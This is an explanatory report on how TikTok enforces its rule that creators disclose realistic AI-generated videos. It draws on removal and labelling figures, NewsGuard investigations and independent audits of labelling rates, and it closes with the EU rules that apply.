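When a creator does not disclose the use of AI in a realistic video, TikTok can add the label itself or remove the video. In August 2023, the text beside the disclosure setting already implied that TikTok could remove undisclosed content, and TikTok has since described the procedure more fully in its filings under the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation. According to TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026), the company removes content that breaks its integrity and authenticity rules, which include the disclosure rule. It notifies the creator, who can appeal, and bans accounts temporarily or permanently for serious or repeated violations. The filing does not show how often TikTok has removed posts for undisclosed AI use.

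### What the removal figures count

The most detailed figures cover the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). TikTok reports how many videos it removed there under its policy on edited media and AI-generated content, and how many carried each kind of label.

| Period | Videos removed under the policy | Videos with a creator label | Videos with an automatic label |
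|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 51,618 | About 6.4 million | About 3 million |
| January–June 2025 | Under 25,000 | Over 8.7 million | About 5.5 million |
| July–December 2025 | 172,621 | 10.2 million | 22.5 million |

The 2024 removal figure comes from Social Media Today's coverage of TikTok's report for that period. The 2024 label figures are calculated from growth rates in *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* (Greer, 2025).

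Greer, a TikTok policy director, summed up the first half of 2025 as "clearer labels, fewer takedowns". Over the next six months, the number of labelled videos more than doubled, but removals rose about sevenfold. TikTok reported that it had trained moderators to find and remove deceptive AI content more quickly, which may explain part of the rise. People may also have posted far more deceptive AI content.

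These removals do not measure how strictly TikTok enforces disclosure, because the same policy also bans deepfakes of private people, fake news broadcasts and misleading edits made without AI, and TikTok does not break the total down by reason. At most 172,621 removals under this policy were for a missing label, and the true number could be a small fraction of that.

Users in the region had viewed the removed videos 516 million times. TikTok removed more videos as misinformation (about 220,000), but those had fewer views, at 462 million.

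TikTok also publishes removal figures for other countries. ITWeb reported 13,369 removals in South Africa in one quarter under the same policy, again without a separate figure for undisclosed AI. The EU's public database of moderation decisions doesn't provide that figure either. *Drowning in AI Slop* found that users cannot filter it for labelling decisions, and that TikTok does not seem to use the database's "synthetic media" tag.

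### NewsGuard's check a week after the launch

NewsGuard, a company that monitors online misinformation, made the first outside check of whether AI-generated videos carried the label. *AI Voice Technology Used to Create Conspiracy Videos on TikTok, at Scale* (Palmer, 2023) described a network of 17 accounts that used AI voices to tell conspiracy stories. The accounts had published about 5,000 videos since June and had 336 million views by 25 September. On 26 September, none of the videos that NewsGuard had identified as AI-narrated carried the new label.

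In one of these videos, a fake Barack Obama defended himself against a baseless story about the death of his former chef. NewsGuard recreated the narrator's introduction with ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software. ElevenLabs' detector rated the original audio as 98% likely to have come from the company's tools.

This is weak evidence about the disclosure setting because TikTok had launched it only a week earlier, so most of the videos were probably posted too early to carry the label. But the disclosure rule had applied since April, before any of the accounts began posting, and creators could have complied with a caption or sticker. The rule's original wording may not have covered an AI narrator over ordinary footage, but a cloned Obama giving an invented statement was much closer to what the rule was meant to cover.

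After NewsGuard contacted TikTok about the network, TikTok said it had removed three accounts for impersonation, removed one video under its manipulated media policy and stopped recommending four other videos because of misinformation. Only the video's removal could have been for a missing disclosure. Impersonation was probably easier to establish, since 13 of the network's 17 accounts imitated news outlets, television shows or well-known TikTok accounts.

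David Rand, who had advised TikTok on the wording of the label, thought it would be of little use against misinformation. People who want to deceive "are not going to put the label on their stuff", he told The New York Times in an article that West Hawaii Today reprinted as *‘AI Obama’ and fake newscasters*. He thought the automatic detection that TikTok was testing would help more, at least in the short term.

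NewsGuard's next check supported his first point. Palmer and Huet (2024), in *TikTok Content Farms Use AI Voiceovers to Mass-Produce Political Misinformation*, identified 41 accounts that used AI narration to spread political falsehoods in English and French. The accounts had published 9,784 videos, with more than 380 million views. On 4 July 2024, over nine months after the setting launched, none of the false or misleading videos carried a label. Automatic labelling was unlikely to catch them, because TikTok had only just begun to read Content Credentials and did not yet read them in audio.

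Eighteen of the accounts also appeared to qualify for payments from TikTok's Creator Fund, so their owners may have had a financial reason to avoid putting viewers off. TikTok had removed 14 of the 41 accounts before NewsGuard asked about them, and eight more disappeared afterwards. The other 19 were still active on 10 July.

NewsGuard's results show that large networks could ignore the rule for months. They don't measure how often ordinary creators disclose AI, because NewsGuard was looking for deceptive accounts. Journalists were still finding such accounts in 2025. Indicator's *101 TikTok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions* refers back to 88 accounts that used AI avatars of real journalists to spread false stories about kidnapped children. TikTok removed many of the hoax accounts and videos that Indicator found that year, but only after Indicator reported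 on them.

### Three billion labels, but out of how many?

TikTok's own totals are more favourable. The company said in May 2024 that 37 million creators had used the disclosure setting. By November 2025, TikTok put the number of labelled videos at more than 1.3 billion, and by July 2026 the total had passed three billion, according to Khusoko (2026). More videos therefore gained a label in those eight months than in the previous two years.

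TikTok has not reported these totals alongside the number of videos that should have been labeled, so three billion could be most of the realistic AI content on the app or a small part of it.

The totals also include labels that the rule does not require, such as those that creators choose to put on cartoons and those that TikTok adds to clips that use its in-app AI effects. One popular effect could add millions of labels without making deceptive videos any easier to recognise.

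In Europe, automatic labels appear to account for most of the recent growth. Between the first and second halves of 2025, the number of videos with a creator label rose by about 18%, while the number with an automatic label roughly quadrupled. The ratio of automatic to creator labels varies widely between countries. In the second half of the year, TikTok reported more than nine automatic labels for every creator label in Slovakia, but only 1.3 in France. Creators may differ in their willingness to disclose, or in how often they use tools that TikTok can recognise.

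### What audits of public posts found

Several research groups have tried to estimate how much AI content carries a label by finding such content themselves and checking it. AI Forensics, which investigates how online platforms work, published the first large audit of this kind for TikTok. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) collected search results in Germany, Poland and Spain on 16 and 26 June 2025. They searched 13 hashtags on general subjects, such as #health, #history and #trump, and examined the top 30 results for each. Two people judged whether each video was AI-generated, without seeing its labels or hashtags.

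About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and the researchers reported that around half of this content carried a label or another disclosure. Creators had added the label themselves on all but one of the labelled videos.

The true share of AI videos with a disclosure may have been somewhat lower than half. The audit reports that 58% had no disclosure on the first date and 41% had none on the second. But in its country figures for the second date, 62% of the AI videos in Spain, 45% in Germany and 23% in Poland had one. Weighted by the number of AI videos found in each country, these figures average about 41% with a disclosure, so the audit may have reported the wrong share for that date.

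Some of the unlabelled videos did not need a label. More than 80% of the AI content was photorealistic, but the rest was not, and even some photorealistic videos showed absurd scenes, such as political leaders as toddlers. The low labelling rate for videos that mixed AI imagery with real footage is more worrying. Only 17% of these were labelled, compared with 53% of videos made entirely with AI, although viewers may well find the mixed ones harder to judge.

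Over 80% of the AI content in TikTok's results came from accounts that the researchers called "agentic" because they appeared to mass-produce AI posts with partly or fully automated tools. AI Forensics studied such TikTok accounts in an August 2025 follow-up. According to the summary in *Drowning in AI Slop*, 30% of the posts had a creator label and 12% had a disclosure in the caption, while TikTok itself had labelled only 1%.

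Labels were rarer still on misinformation. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) examined posts from October 2025 on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Professional fact-checkers assessed 500 posts per platform and country, drawn so that widely viewed posts were more likely to be selected. AI-generated images or video appeared in 24% of the misinformation on TikTok, the highest share of the six. Across all the platforms, 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation was visibly labelled. The study also gives a figure of 14% for TikTok, but this appears to be TikTok's contribution to the 16.5% rather than its own labelling rate, because the platform figures add up to roughly that total.

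The most recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. The researchers searched for 15 words linked to risks such as war, disasters and elections, and five linked to AI. On TikTok, 21% of all collected posts carried an AI label, and creators had applied 37% of those labels.

Three of the researchers then checked a random subsample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform, against the European Commission's definition of a deepfake. Among the posts found with the risk-related words, they identified 43 deepfakes, and 14 of these (33%) carried a label from the creator or the platform. Even if the 43 were a random sample of such deepfakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. Too few of the 43 were from TikTok to give a useful estimate for that platform. The deepfakes in the subsample, including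 those found with AI-related words, had a median of 160,000 views.

### Why the rates do not form a trend

The four results come from studies that measured different things, so they may not reflect a real trend, even though they seem to show labelling getting much worse in late 2025 and then recovering.

| Posts from | AI content examined | What counted as disclosure | Share disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
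| June 2025 | AI imagery in TikTok search results | Labels, captions, hashtags and stickers | About half |
| August 2025 | Posts by "agentic" accounts on TikTok | Labels and captions | About 43% |
| October 2025 | AI-made misinformation on six platforms | Any clear label from the platform or creator | 16.5% |
| August 2026 | Deepfakes on risky subjects on four platforms | Platforms' standard labels, including creator labels | 33% |

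The choice of content probably matters most. Someone who makes AI history videos has less reason to hide the use of AI than someone who invents war footage, so a sample of misinformation should contain fewer labels even if TikTok's enforcement is the same. The last two studies also include platforms with different rules, such as X, which does not require creators to disclose AI use.

Audit results also depend on whether captions count as disclosure. An audit that counts only standard labels misses creators who followed TikTok's rule by writing a caption. But AI Forensics found disclosure hashtags that viewers could see only after expanding a long description, and counting those makes disclosure look more useful to viewers than it was.

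All four studies share two further problems. They can only examine posts that are still online, so if TikTok removes many unlabelled fakes, the remaining posts will appear better labelled. Three of the TikTok deepfakes in the 2026 audit, including one with a label, had gone when they were checked again two to four weeks later. People who classify posts by eye will also miss the most convincing fakes. If those are less likely to carry a label, the true labelling rates are lower than the studies suggest.

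There is better evidence that creators now apply a smaller share of the labels. They had applied nearly all of those that AI Forensics found in June 2025, but only 37% of those on TikTok in the 2026 sample. In TikTok's European figures, creators' share also fell, from about 61% to 31% during 2025, assuming few videos carried both labels.

TikTok reported about 5.5 million automatic labels in the European Economic Area for the first half of 2025, but AI Forensics found only one in the search results it examined during that period. One possible reason is that many of the automatic labels were on clips made with TikTok's own effects, which are unlikely to rank highly in searches for news or history.

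### What EU law expects

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including TikTok, to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, public health and other public interests. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes, along with an easy way for users to mark such content, as one way to do this. *Drowning in AI Slop* explains that labelling is clearly expected but not a direct legal duty. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend labelling. The disinformation code, a benchmark for compliance with the Act, commits TikTok to warning users about manipulative AI content and detecting it proactively.

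The Act also requires platforms to enforce their own terms. TikTok chose to make disclosure compulsory for creators, so in the EU it now has a legal duty to enforce that rule.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required providers of AI generators to put machine-readable marks in their output, with four extra months for systems already on the market. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, such as a company advertising a product, must visibly disclose it unless they are acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. That exemption could cover a large share of TikTok's users, who may be bound only by TikTok's own rule when they post a deepfake for fun.
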